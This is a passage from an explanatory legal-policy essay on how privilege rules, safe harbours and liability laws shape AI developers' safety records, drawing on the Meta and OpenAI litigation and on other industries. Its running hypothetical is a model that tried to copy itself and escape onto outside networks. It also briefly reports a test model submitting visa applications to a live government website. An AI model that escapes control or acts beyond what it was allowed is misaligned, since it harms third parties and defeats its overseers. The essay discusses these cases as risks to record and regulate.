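A second dispute in the same litigation was about when a company gives up its privilege by changing its explanation. Before the lawsuits, OpenAI deleted two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, made from pirated books. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* says OpenAI gave "non-use" as the reason, but claimed privilege when authors asked for more detail. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025), OpenAI later retracted that reason.

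In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege. She rejected the authors' other argument, which relied on the crime-fraud exception. That exception removes the privilege from advice sought to further a crime or fraud. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that she thought the messages could help show whether OpenAI had infringed copyright wilfully, which would raise the damages.

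OpenAI objected, and the case went to District Judge Sidney Stein. At a hearing in January, he said the company's changes of position were "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But Stein reversed the waiver ruling in his *Opinion & Order* (2026) of 6 February. His main reason was that OpenAI "did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026).

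Sterne Kessler reads the decision to mean that a company can deny wrongdoing without opening its legal advice to examination. A developer accused of consciously disregarding a risk could therefore deny the accusation and still withhold its lawyers' advice. But it could not tell the jury that its lawyers had approved the model's release and then withhold that advice.

### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

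The dispute over Meta's research on teenagers bears more directly on safety records, because it concerns advice to change them. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer-protection law. The documents Meta handed over included four with researchers' messages about advice from the company's lawyers. When the District pointed them out in 2025, Meta claimed privilege and took them back.

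In October 2025 the trial judge, Yvonne Williams, sided with the District in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The messages dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third document concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned changes to a presentation for executives about harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had used words such as "remove", "block" and "limit".

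Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which in the District also covers misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". She found probable cause to believe Meta had used its lawyers' advice to "obfuscate its potential liability". Probable cause is a low standard, and she wrote in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had engaged in a crime, fraud or misconduct. Meta said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

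Williams rejected the District's claim that Meta had waived its privilege by talking about its research in public. In a 2021 interview, a senior executive had denied that Meta buries research it doesn't like. Williams held that such a statement waives the privilege only if it reveals a privileged communication. Executives at a frontier developer can therefore praise its safety research without exposing their lawyers' advice, although the praise may cause other legal trouble.

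On 5 January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she accused Meta of trying to recharacterise the messages through "sleight of hand".

### The California rulings on the same documents

A week later, a federal magistrate judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. Berman (2026) goes through his ruling document by document in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*. The judge agreed that advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, can lose its privilege, but he found no destruction. Staff had discussed changing a study proposal, though they kept the wording. They had redesigned the study and altered the slides, but Meta still had the earlier versions.

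He therefore ordered Meta to produce the versions from before and after the advice. The plaintiffs could compare them to see what had changed, even though they could not use the lawyers' messages. If any of those versions turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could try again. He also explained that he was applying a different legal standard from the one in the District.

On 15 January a state court in Los Angeles also upheld the privilege. It ruled that lawyers may advise a client confidentially on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

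The California rulings give a developer good reason to keep every version of its risk register. If a lawyer suggests softening an entry, the lawyer's message may be privileged, but the original and revised entries are not. The company can defend the advice only if it still has both versions.

These rulings protect a plaintiff much less if the lawyer gives the advice before the company runs a test or an engineer writes an entry. If the company cancels the test on the lawyer's recommendation, there are no results to compare, and if the engineer follows advice not to write the entry, there is no first version.

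### Ordinary advice or misconduct

On 26 January two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, asked the District's highest court to reverse Williams. Their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that lawyers routinely warn staff that their documents may come out in court. Lawyers also correct loose wording, such as an employee's guess presented as the company's conclusion, or a non-lawyer's legal judgement like "this is negligence". All such advice makes a lawsuit harder to win, so a ban on "obfuscating" liability could cover almost anything a company lawyer does.

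The groups add that Williams should have considered sworn statements from Meta's employees, as the federal judge in California did. They also object to her second reason, given in January, that the messages were direct evidence of a fraud on consumers. By that reasoning, any company accused of fraud could lose its privilege over relevant legal advice.

The groups' argument about wording is persuasive. An engineer who writes "the model tried to escape" after one ambiguous result has claimed too much, and a lawyer who points this out improves the record. But the groups represent companies that want strong privilege, and their examples are milder than the messages Williams described. Removing a finding because investigators might use it doesn't make the research more accurate. After Babel's *Meta's Legal Team Abandoned Its Ethical Duties*, an opinion piece, compares Meta's lawyers to tobacco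 industry lawyers, who used privilege to suppress research on smoking. The comparison holds only if Meta's lawyers had findings buried, which Meta denies and Williams did not decide.

### What the appeal court decided

Meta had asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that would have made Williams withdraw her rulings before the trial. The court refused on 16 July 2026. It said it would step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

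The court held only that any mistake Williams made was not clear enough to justify this unusual remedy. It did not hold that Meta had committed fraud, that Williams had defined misconduct correctly, or that lawyers may not advise researchers about wording. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) summarises the decision in much the same way, although it was on the losing side. Meta still had to hand over the messages, and an ordinary appeal after the trial could not undo what the District's lawyers had learned from them.

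In California, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang rejected another attempt by state attorneys general to use the crime-fraud exception. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that he ordered Meta to produce the original version of the slides.

### When a company claims too much

Meta's broader privilege claims began to fail that summer because a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice. During a trial of several states' claims in August, Meta tried to stop a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, from testifying that its lawyers had pressed him to change his findings. Gonzalez Rogers refused a general ban and would not protect the fact that "a lawyer with a business hat on told him to change things", according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal,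 business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She did protect one document that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion.

If other judges agree, privilege will be weak when lawyers comment on a safety test that is still under way, which is when developers would most like to use it.

In September Gonzalez Rogers ordered Meta to reconsider 300 privilege claims. Atkins (2026), in *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", citing Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The next month Meta agreed to a much larger review, overseen by a retired judge.

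Infobae's *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes a 13 November motion in which the plaintiffs say Meta has found that about 93% of the documents reviewed were wrongly withheld or redacted as privileged. They want the judge to tell jurors about this at a trial in February. Meta calls the motion a litigation tactic that exaggerates routine disputes, and has said the released files are a small fraction of the more than 2.4 million documents it had produced.

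In 2022 the FTC said Meta had conceded that more than half of a sample of its privilege claims in an antitrust case were unfounded, according to Law & Crime's *Judge Orders Meta to Review Privilege Claims After FTC Reported 'Shocking' Concession*. Boasberg, the judge in the Clark Hill case, ordered Meta to re-examine 2,500 more claims. A developer that marks its whole risk register as privileged could likewise lose credibility when it tries to protect the few documents that really are legal advice.

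### Showing the record to auditors and regulators

A company usually waives attorney-client privilege when it shows a document to an outsider. Directors act for the client, so the company can safely report to them, but its auditors and the banks selling its shares are outsiders. A company normally loses work-product protection only if it gives the document to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), for example, the D.C. Circuit held that Dow Chemical had not lost this protection by showing a document to its auditor.

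A company that shows a privileged document to a regulator risks losing the privilege against private plaintiffs too. Some companies have argued for "selective waiver", which would let them show a document to the government and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Most federal appeals courts have rejected this argument. The Ninth Circuit did so in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), even though the government had agreed to keep the documents confidential. Under a federal rule, an intentional disclosure exposes other privileged documents on the same subject only if fairness requires the court to consider them together with the disclosed document.

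Many of the documents that regulators want from a frontier developer were never privileged, because the company writes them for officials to read, as the law requires. Examples include the summaries of catastrophic risks required by California and the safety reports for the EU's AI Office. If the only candid analysis is in the lawyers' files, the company must either write another one for the regulator or risk waiving its privilege. The company could also have its lawyers hire an outside evaluator to keep the evaluation privileged, but it might then have to stop the evaluator from publishing anything.

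Congressional committees can disregard legal privilege but usually respect it, according to King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege*. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel v. Commission* (2010) that communications with in-house lawyers are not protected in the European Commission's competition investigations. Nobody has yet tested whether the same rule applies under the AI Act, so an American developer that relies on its own legal department cannot be sure that its communications with those lawyers would be protected.

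### The cost to safety

The best evidence on how this secrecy affects safety work comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, because recommendations would make a report look like business advice. Lawyers also limited direct contact between investigators and the company's staff, and sometimes preferred investigators who didn't already know the company's systems. Few employees saw the findings, and lawyers increasingly asked for no written report.

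Capital One and the later cases help to explain these habits. When judges ordered companies to hand over written reports, lawyers began having fewer written. Restricting the privilege therefore doesn't guarantee a better record. Schwarcz and his colleagues would instead protect breach investigations whether or not lawyers run them, and require companies to disclose specified technical evidence. Their proposal would take a change in the law.

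Researchers can learn from interviews how lawyers behave, but not how many later breaches a written report would have prevented. After a breach, the company also knows that something is wrong and usually has to restore its systems, whereas nothing forces it to act on a speculative risk like the one in the self-copying entry. If that entry is kept in the lawyers' files, the engineers who could repeat the test may never hear about the result.

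Privilege also changes the incentives in the earlier worked example. There, the company's expected liability was $1.8 million a year if it recorded the risk and ignored it, $0.6 million if it recorded nothing, and $0.3 million if it recorded the risk and took the precaution. Suppose the company puts the entry under privilege, the claim succeeds half the time, and a jury that never sees the entry decides as if it didn't exist. The expected liability for ignoring the entry falls to $1.2 million, so the company would pay up to $0.9 million a year for the precaution, instead of $1.5 million. Since the precaution prevents $1 million of expected harm a year, the company might now refuse it at a price between $0.9 million and $1 million, even though it would be worth buying.

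Privilege makes it cheaper to record a risk, and some engineers may be franker with a lawyer than in a shared register. On these figures, though, recording a risk and ignoring it still costs twice as much as leaving it out. Privilege weakens the company's incentive to omit the risk, but also its incentive to act on a risk it has recorded.

### One privileged record or two separate ones

A company can put its whole analysis under privilege, or keep an ordinary factual record and ask for legal advice in a separate document.

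| | Whole analysis under privilege | Factual record and separate legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can work from it? | The lawyers and a few managers | The engineers, with managers also seeing the advice |
| What can a plaintiff obtain? | The underlying facts, and the whole analysis if the claim fails | The factual record, but normally not the advice |
| Can the company use it in its own defence? | Only by giving up the privilege | Yes, the factual record |
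| Can auditors and regulators see it? | Yes, but the company risks waiver | Yes, if the company keeps the advice back |
| What is the main drawback? | Safety staff may not learn about the danger | A jury may read an embarrassing entry |

The third row matters in the hospital's suit because a company that had repeated the test and cut off the model's access to outside networks would want the jury to know. It could produce dated entries from a factual record, but if the whole record were privileged, it would have to either withhold its best evidence or reveal everything its lawyers had written on the subject. Full privilege therefore suits a careless developer better than a careful one, since a company that did nothing has less to lose by withholding its record.

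For a standing risk register, the separate arrangement is usually better, because a court probably wouldn't treat the register as privileged anyway. Full privilege makes more sense for a short investigation after an incident, when a lawsuit is likely and the company has a genuine legal question to answer. Even then, the safety team needs its own account of what went wrong.

In the self-copying example, the test result, the severity rating, the owner and the next step would stay in the register. A separate memo from counsel would discuss whether the company had to report the result and how a court might view a delay. The arrangement fails if staff move the worrying facts into the memo and leave only a bland entry in the register. The lawyers' file would then hold the only full account of the danger, as apparently happened at Clark Hill.

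## Safe harbours and other changes to the law

Legal privilege keeps a company's analysis from plaintiffs, but often keeps it from the company's own engineers too. A legislature could instead let the engineers use the record freely and limit what outsiders can do with it. A rule of this kind, called a safe harbour, protects a company from a stated consequence, such as a fine, if it meets stated conditions. US authorities have offered safe harbours to polluters, hospitals, pilots, road departments and the targets of cyberattacks, and some people now want them for AI.

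### What a safe harbour can protect

A law can keep a document out of court, reduce a regulator's penalties, limit the damages that injured people can claim, or keep a report from the public. A company may have one of these protections without the others. For example, a plaintiff may still obtain a report through discovery even if it is exempt from public-records requests.

| What the law protects | Usual conditions | Usual exclusions | Main way to abuse it |
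|---|---|---|---|
| The document, from use in court | Staff wrote or collected it for a specified safety programme | Original records, and facts available elsewhere | Putting damaging facts only in the protected file |
| The company, from penalties | It promptly reports a violation and corrects it | Serious harm, repeat violations and crimes | Reporting trivial violations to look cooperative |
| The company, from damages | It publishes a safety plan or passes an audit | Intentional or reckless harm | Doing the paperwork and taking little care |
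| The report, from public release | It goes to a named agency or safety body | Court orders and some other agencies | Hiding a danger from people who could avoid it |

Protection from penalties is a poor fit for the self-copying entry because it applies to violations, and a company that records one ambiguous test result may not have committed any.

### Environmental audits

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. A company must normally report a violation within 21 days of discovering it, correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent another. If it found the violation through a systematic audit, the EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was. The company may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeat violations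 and those that caused serious harm, and it doesn't stop anyone else from suing.

Companies have reported violations at thousands of facilities under this policy. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared these violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions.

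Short and Toffel studied the same policy. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the authorities had recently taken enforcement action against them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that reported violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The 2011 study compared them with similar facilities that had not reported, but those that reported may have had managers already trying to improve.

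Many states went further than the EPA and made environmental audits privileged, starting with Oregon in 1993. The EPA opposed these laws because they could hide evidence of violations, and several states narrowed them under its pressure. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that such laws led factories to conduct more audits. If that is right, fear of inspection may have encouraged honesty more than privilege did. Frontier developers have less reason to fear inspection, because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions but may be unable to discover an ambiguous test result that nobody recorded.

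### Hospitals and roads

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally prevents plaintiffs from obtaining a hospital's analyses of its own errors for use in federal or state court. To get this protection, the hospital sends the analyses to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that studies reports from many hospitals. The Act doesn't cover medical records or information that the hospital keeps for other purposes, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. It also has an exception for evidence of a crime, if that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

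Hospitals have tried to extend this protection. One in Jacksonville, Florida, claimed that the protection covered its records of harmful incidents, even though the state's constitution entitles patients to see those records. Florida's highest court rejected the claim in 2017.

By 2019, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, according to the inspector general of the federal health department. It is harder to show that patients became safer. The inspector general's reviewers estimated that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm from their care in October 2008, shortly before the Act's main regulations took effect, and 25% in October 2018. These figures don't show a large effect from the Act, but the comparison is crude because treatments and many other safety programmes also changed over the decade.

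Federal highway law has a similar rule. States and counties survey dangerous road sites so they can apply for federal money to fix them, and plaintiffs can't use the surveys in lawsuits over accidents at those sites. Congress adopted the rule after states complained that the surveys would expose them to liability before they could make the repairs.

*Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) arose from a fatal crash at an intersection in Washington State. The county had already applied for money to improve the intersection, and it won approval three weeks after the crash. The victim's husband asked for the intersection's accident history. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal rule that let the county's public works department withhold the accident reports it had collected for its application. The husband could still get reports that the sheriff had gathered for law enforcement.

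Like the developer in the self-copying example, the county had recorded a danger and not yet fixed it. The highway rule also shows that a document can be public and still be inadmissible in court. For several years, until 2012, federal law required states to publish descriptions of their most dangerous road sites. Drivers could read these descriptions, but plaintiffs couldn't use them as evidence. No published study appears to have isolated the rule's effect on the honesty of the surveys or on road deaths.

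### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington, D.C. hit a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding about the crew's instructions, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement, and it won't fine or suspend a pilot for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. Pilots get no protection for crimes or accidents.

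NASA has received about two million reports. Denmark offers a clearer comparison of reporting before and after protection. In 2001 it made incident reporting compulsory for pilots and air traffic controllers, but also promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Its air traffic service received 980 reports over the next year, up from 15 the year before. Compulsion probably explains some of the rise, but controllers could hardly have been prosecuted for failing to report incidents that only they knew about, so the promise must have mattered too.

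Flying has become much safer since the 1970s. The FAA says a joint programme with airlines, which relied partly on shared safety data, helped cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Better engines, simulators and collision warnings also helped, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from safety reporting.

Airlines can also disclose their own violations to the FAA in return for leniency, and Southwest Airlines showed how a company might abuse this. In March 2007, it told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for about another week with an FAA supervisor's approval, and later found cracks in six of them. The airline eventually paid $7.5 million.

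The NASA system protects the person who writes the report, a protection most AI proposals neglect. It would help an engineer who fears appearing on an attorney general's list of worried staff, even if the company remained fully liable. But thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so NASA can hide a name and still pass on a useful lesson. A report from one of a handful of frontier AI developers would be much harder to disguise.

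### Sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a malicious server. Nobody can sue a company for sharing these signs in the way the Act prescribes, and the government must keep them out of public-records releases. The company must remove irrelevant personal data before sharing them. The Act doesn't excuse any weakness in the company's security that let the attackers in.

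Sharing rose at first, but the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators passing through the department's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One important contributor, a federal agency, had stopped sharing because of security concerns. The legal protection did not change over that period, so immunity was not enough to sustain sharing. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 and revived it temporarily the following month, so a company would need to check that the protection is in force before relying on it.

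### Protecting AI reports and auditors

Airlines and hospitals report kinds of events that have happened, or nearly happened, many times before. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers report anticipated risks as well. Its list of reportable information includes evidence that a model can replicate itself, so the ambiguous result in the self-copying entry might qualify. Governments would receive the fullest reports. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, but not about how a company trained its model.

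The paper acknowledges that reports could increase a developer's legal liability, and that a duty to disclose test results could discourage rigorous testing. It proposes safe harbours modelled on environmental and financial law, but does not specify whether they would cover penalties, damages or both, and gives no evidence on how well the environmental precedents worked. It also suggests removing the developer's name from some reports, though it says readers may recognise the developer from the tests. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where some co-authors worked, and the company would benefit from the proposal.

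*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safe harbour that would mainly protect outside auditors and researchers. It would cover those who test in good faith under disclosed rules, report responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Without this protection, an auditor with little money might refuse to examine the most dangerous models for fear that a developer would sue over a critical report. Developers could promise much of it by contract, without waiting for a new law.

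The paper argues against a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay for harm within the scope of an audit. It also urges caution about shielding developers, and argues that the case for a shield is strongest when users cause harm deliberately and the developer could not plausibly have prevented it, even with best practice. The self-copying model meets neither condition, because no user told it to escape and the developer could have cut off its network access.

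The White House has tried both threats and leniency. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then said developers must immediately disclose such incidents. Anthropic's report shows that a company may come forward without a safe harbour, although silence would have been risky in this case because the applications were already in the government's own system.

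In November the same task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report citing an unnamed official. Officials feared that the agencies' old standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing important information. The recommendation applies only to agencies and wouldn't stop the hospital from suing.

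Such leniency might encourage more reports, but companies may not have to report everything that matters. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

### Limiting developers' liability

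Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from damages when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation, tell professionals about the product's known failures, and update this material within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure. They would get no protection for recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

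The RISE Act would not help with the self-copying entry, because no professional was using the model to serve a client. For a product the bill did cover, a dated entry could prove when the developer discovered a failure, which is when the 30 days began. A company that wrote nothing down might be able to claim a later date. The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026.

Illinois considered a much broader shield, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes these as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train (*It's just a bill*, Capitol Fax, 2026). To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must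 not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to the official synopsis in *Bill Status for SB 3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a developer could also satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to follow EU safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". By May OpenAI had changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes its written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". OpenAI explained that it had supported other parts of the bill and had not commented on the safe harbour. This explanation understates its earlier support, since the bill's sponsor had called it an OpenAI initiative.

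Both companies then endorsed a rival bill, SB 315, and the governor signed it on 6 July. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It also bars private plaintiffs from suing under the act itself. That bar protects a company much less than SB 3444 would have, because the hospital could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. New York's law has the same bar, but California's SB 53 doesn't expressly include one, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

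California's SB 813 lost its main protection for AI developers before it became law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. To be approved, these bodies would have had to explain how they would deal with several risks, including models that act on their own or escape.

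A later version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors. Legislators dropped that plan too. The text Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves audits voluntary and gives a state agency until 2028 to decide which auditors qualify. Senator Jerry McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January.

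The signed law makes a qualifying audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer could therefore tell the jury in the hospital case that it had passed an audit, though a judge might have allowed this without the law. The law doesn't limit damages or keep the risk record or the audit report out of discovery. It covers harm from developing a model as well as from using one, so it could apply to a model the company never sold.

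Several newer proposals in Congress would increase developers' liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill under which a developer could face civil and criminal liability if it "knew, or had reason to know" that its agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. An entry in the risk record about this ability would prove that the developer knew, but a developer that recorded nothing could still be liable if it had reason to know. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws.

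The override could remove more liability than any safe harbour if it covered ordinary state injury law as well as AI statutes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the party will do about AI.

### Whether immunity removes the reason for care

The main objection to a damages shield is that a company that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that SB 3444 offered "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, of Drexel University, said that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed the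 rival bill, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll was by an interested group and didn't test whether the shield would have caused accidents.

OpenAI told *Wired* that SB 3444's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. A supporter could also argue that a company with less fear of lawsuits can test and record more freely. That might be true if the shield covered every kind of carelessness, but SB 3444 excluded recklessness, and the self-copying entry would be evidence of recklessness.

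In the earlier worked example, the company's expected liability under present law was $0.6 million a year if it did not record the risk, $1.8 million if it recorded the risk and ignored it, and $0.3 million if it recorded it and took the precaution.

Suppose a jury would find the company reckless only in cases where it would have awarded punitive damages. Under SB 3444, a company that recorded nothing would then owe nothing, while one that recorded the risk and ignored it would still have an expected liability of $1.2 million. The shield therefore leaves the added liability from recording the risk and ignoring it as large as before, but removes the $0.3 million that the company could previously save by recording the risk and acting on it.

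SB 3444 would also have gone further than the safe harbours for pollution, hospitals, aviation, roads and cyber threats. Those safe harbours may deprive an injured person of some evidence, but none generally excuses a company from paying for the injuries it causes.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, so what the company knew would be irrelevant to compensation. US law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed extending it to AI. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues that those who develop and release the most powerful AI systems should be strictly liable for catastrophic harm the systems cause.

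Such a law would have to specify whether it covered a model that escaped before its release. The hospital would still have to prove that the model caused the damage, and the "cause" field of the self-copying entry might help it do so. But the company could no longer avoid paying compensation by claiming that it could not have known about the danger.

Even under strict liability, a company's knowledge of a risk would probably count towards punitive damages. In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville* (1986), New Jersey's highest court allowed punitive damages in a strict-liability asbestos case because the manufacturer had knowingly exposed people to a serious danger. Ramakrishnan expects AI developers to face the same problem. Legislators could avoid it by barring punitive damages, as federal law does for nuclear accidents when the government has agreed to cover the operator's liability.

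By contrast, a 2024 paper by Weil proposed letting courts award punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger, uninsurable one, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. What the company knew would also matter less, because the award would depend on the size of the risk.

The worked example gives these results, in millions of dollars a year:

| Rule | No entry, no action | Entry, no action | Entry and action | Most the company would pay for the precaution instead of staying silent |
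|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present negligence law | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Negligence, with the entry barred from court | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Damages shield, except for recklessness | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict liability, with punitive damages | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict liability, without punitive damages | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under strict liability the company bears all of the expected harm, so it is willing to pay the full $1 million that the precaution is worth to society. If courts can still award punitive damages, recording the risk and ignoring it costs the company $0.6 million more than not recording it, which is half the extra cost under present law. Without punitive damages, recording the risk adds no cost, and the company still has good reason to act on it.

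These results assume that the company can pay. If it has only $1 billion, strict liability makes the precaution worth only $0.5 million to it. Legislators could require insurance, but Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to be more useful for everyday operational risks than for the fundamentally uncertain dangers of developing frontier models. Strict liability therefore works better for a costly accident that a company can survive than for mass casualties.

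### A narrow protection for the self-copying entry

If the entry could not be used as evidence in court, the engineer could write it without adding to the company's expected liability. This would also remove the pressure the entry creates to act, so the company would spend at most $0.3 million on the precaution instead of $1.5 million. Keeping the entry from the public would spare the company an alarming headline, but the hospital could still obtain it through discovery.

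A narrower law could protect only the engineer's judgement. It would bar plaintiffs from using the "hazard", "cause" and "severity" fields to prove carelessness or conscious disregard, but let them use the test result, the logs and the record of what managers did next. Federal law already makes a similar distinction for air crash investigations. Plaintiffs in damages suits cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's published conclusions about the cause of a crash, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

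The protection would need conditions. The company might have to send the entry to a regulator within 30 days, repeat the test by a fixed date and record the reasons for its decisions. It would lose the protection if it missed a deadline, deleted an earlier version or told the public something that contradicted the entry.

If the company met these conditions but took no precaution, its expected liability would be about $0.6 million, the same as if it had stayed silent. If it ignored the entry, its expected liability would return to $1.8 million. Staying silent would still be slightly cheaper than meeting the conditions, because the company would save the cost of repeating the test. Legislators would therefore have to require such entries or offer a small reward for them.

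A company could abuse this arrangement by running a token test and writing a plausible reason for doing nothing. The regulator would need staff who could recognise this, and they might not be able to if nobody knows how to test for the danger properly.

The engineer's testimony is a harder problem. Keeping the entry out of evidence does little for the company if the engineer can tell a jury about the same worry from memory. But if the law bars that testimony too, the hospital may lose its best witness, and the company could silence a critic by entering the critic's concern in the protected register. A reasonable compromise would let the engineer testify about what the model did and what managers were told, but not read out the severity rating, though jurors might still guess it.

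The evidence from other industries is mixed, so legislators could give the protection an end date and require a review before renewing it. The reviewers would have to look at which risks companies had recorded as well as how many, since many entries about minor problems would repeat the EPA's experience.

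## Writing an entry that is candid and can be defended

No US statute gives the self-copying entry this kind of protection, so the engineer who writes it should assume that a plaintiff's lawyer may read it. Much of the damage it could do in court comes from the words "none agreed" and the lack of explanation around them. A safety engineer would object to the same faults, so careful drafting can help both the company's engineers and its legal defence.

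### Drafting the entry step by step

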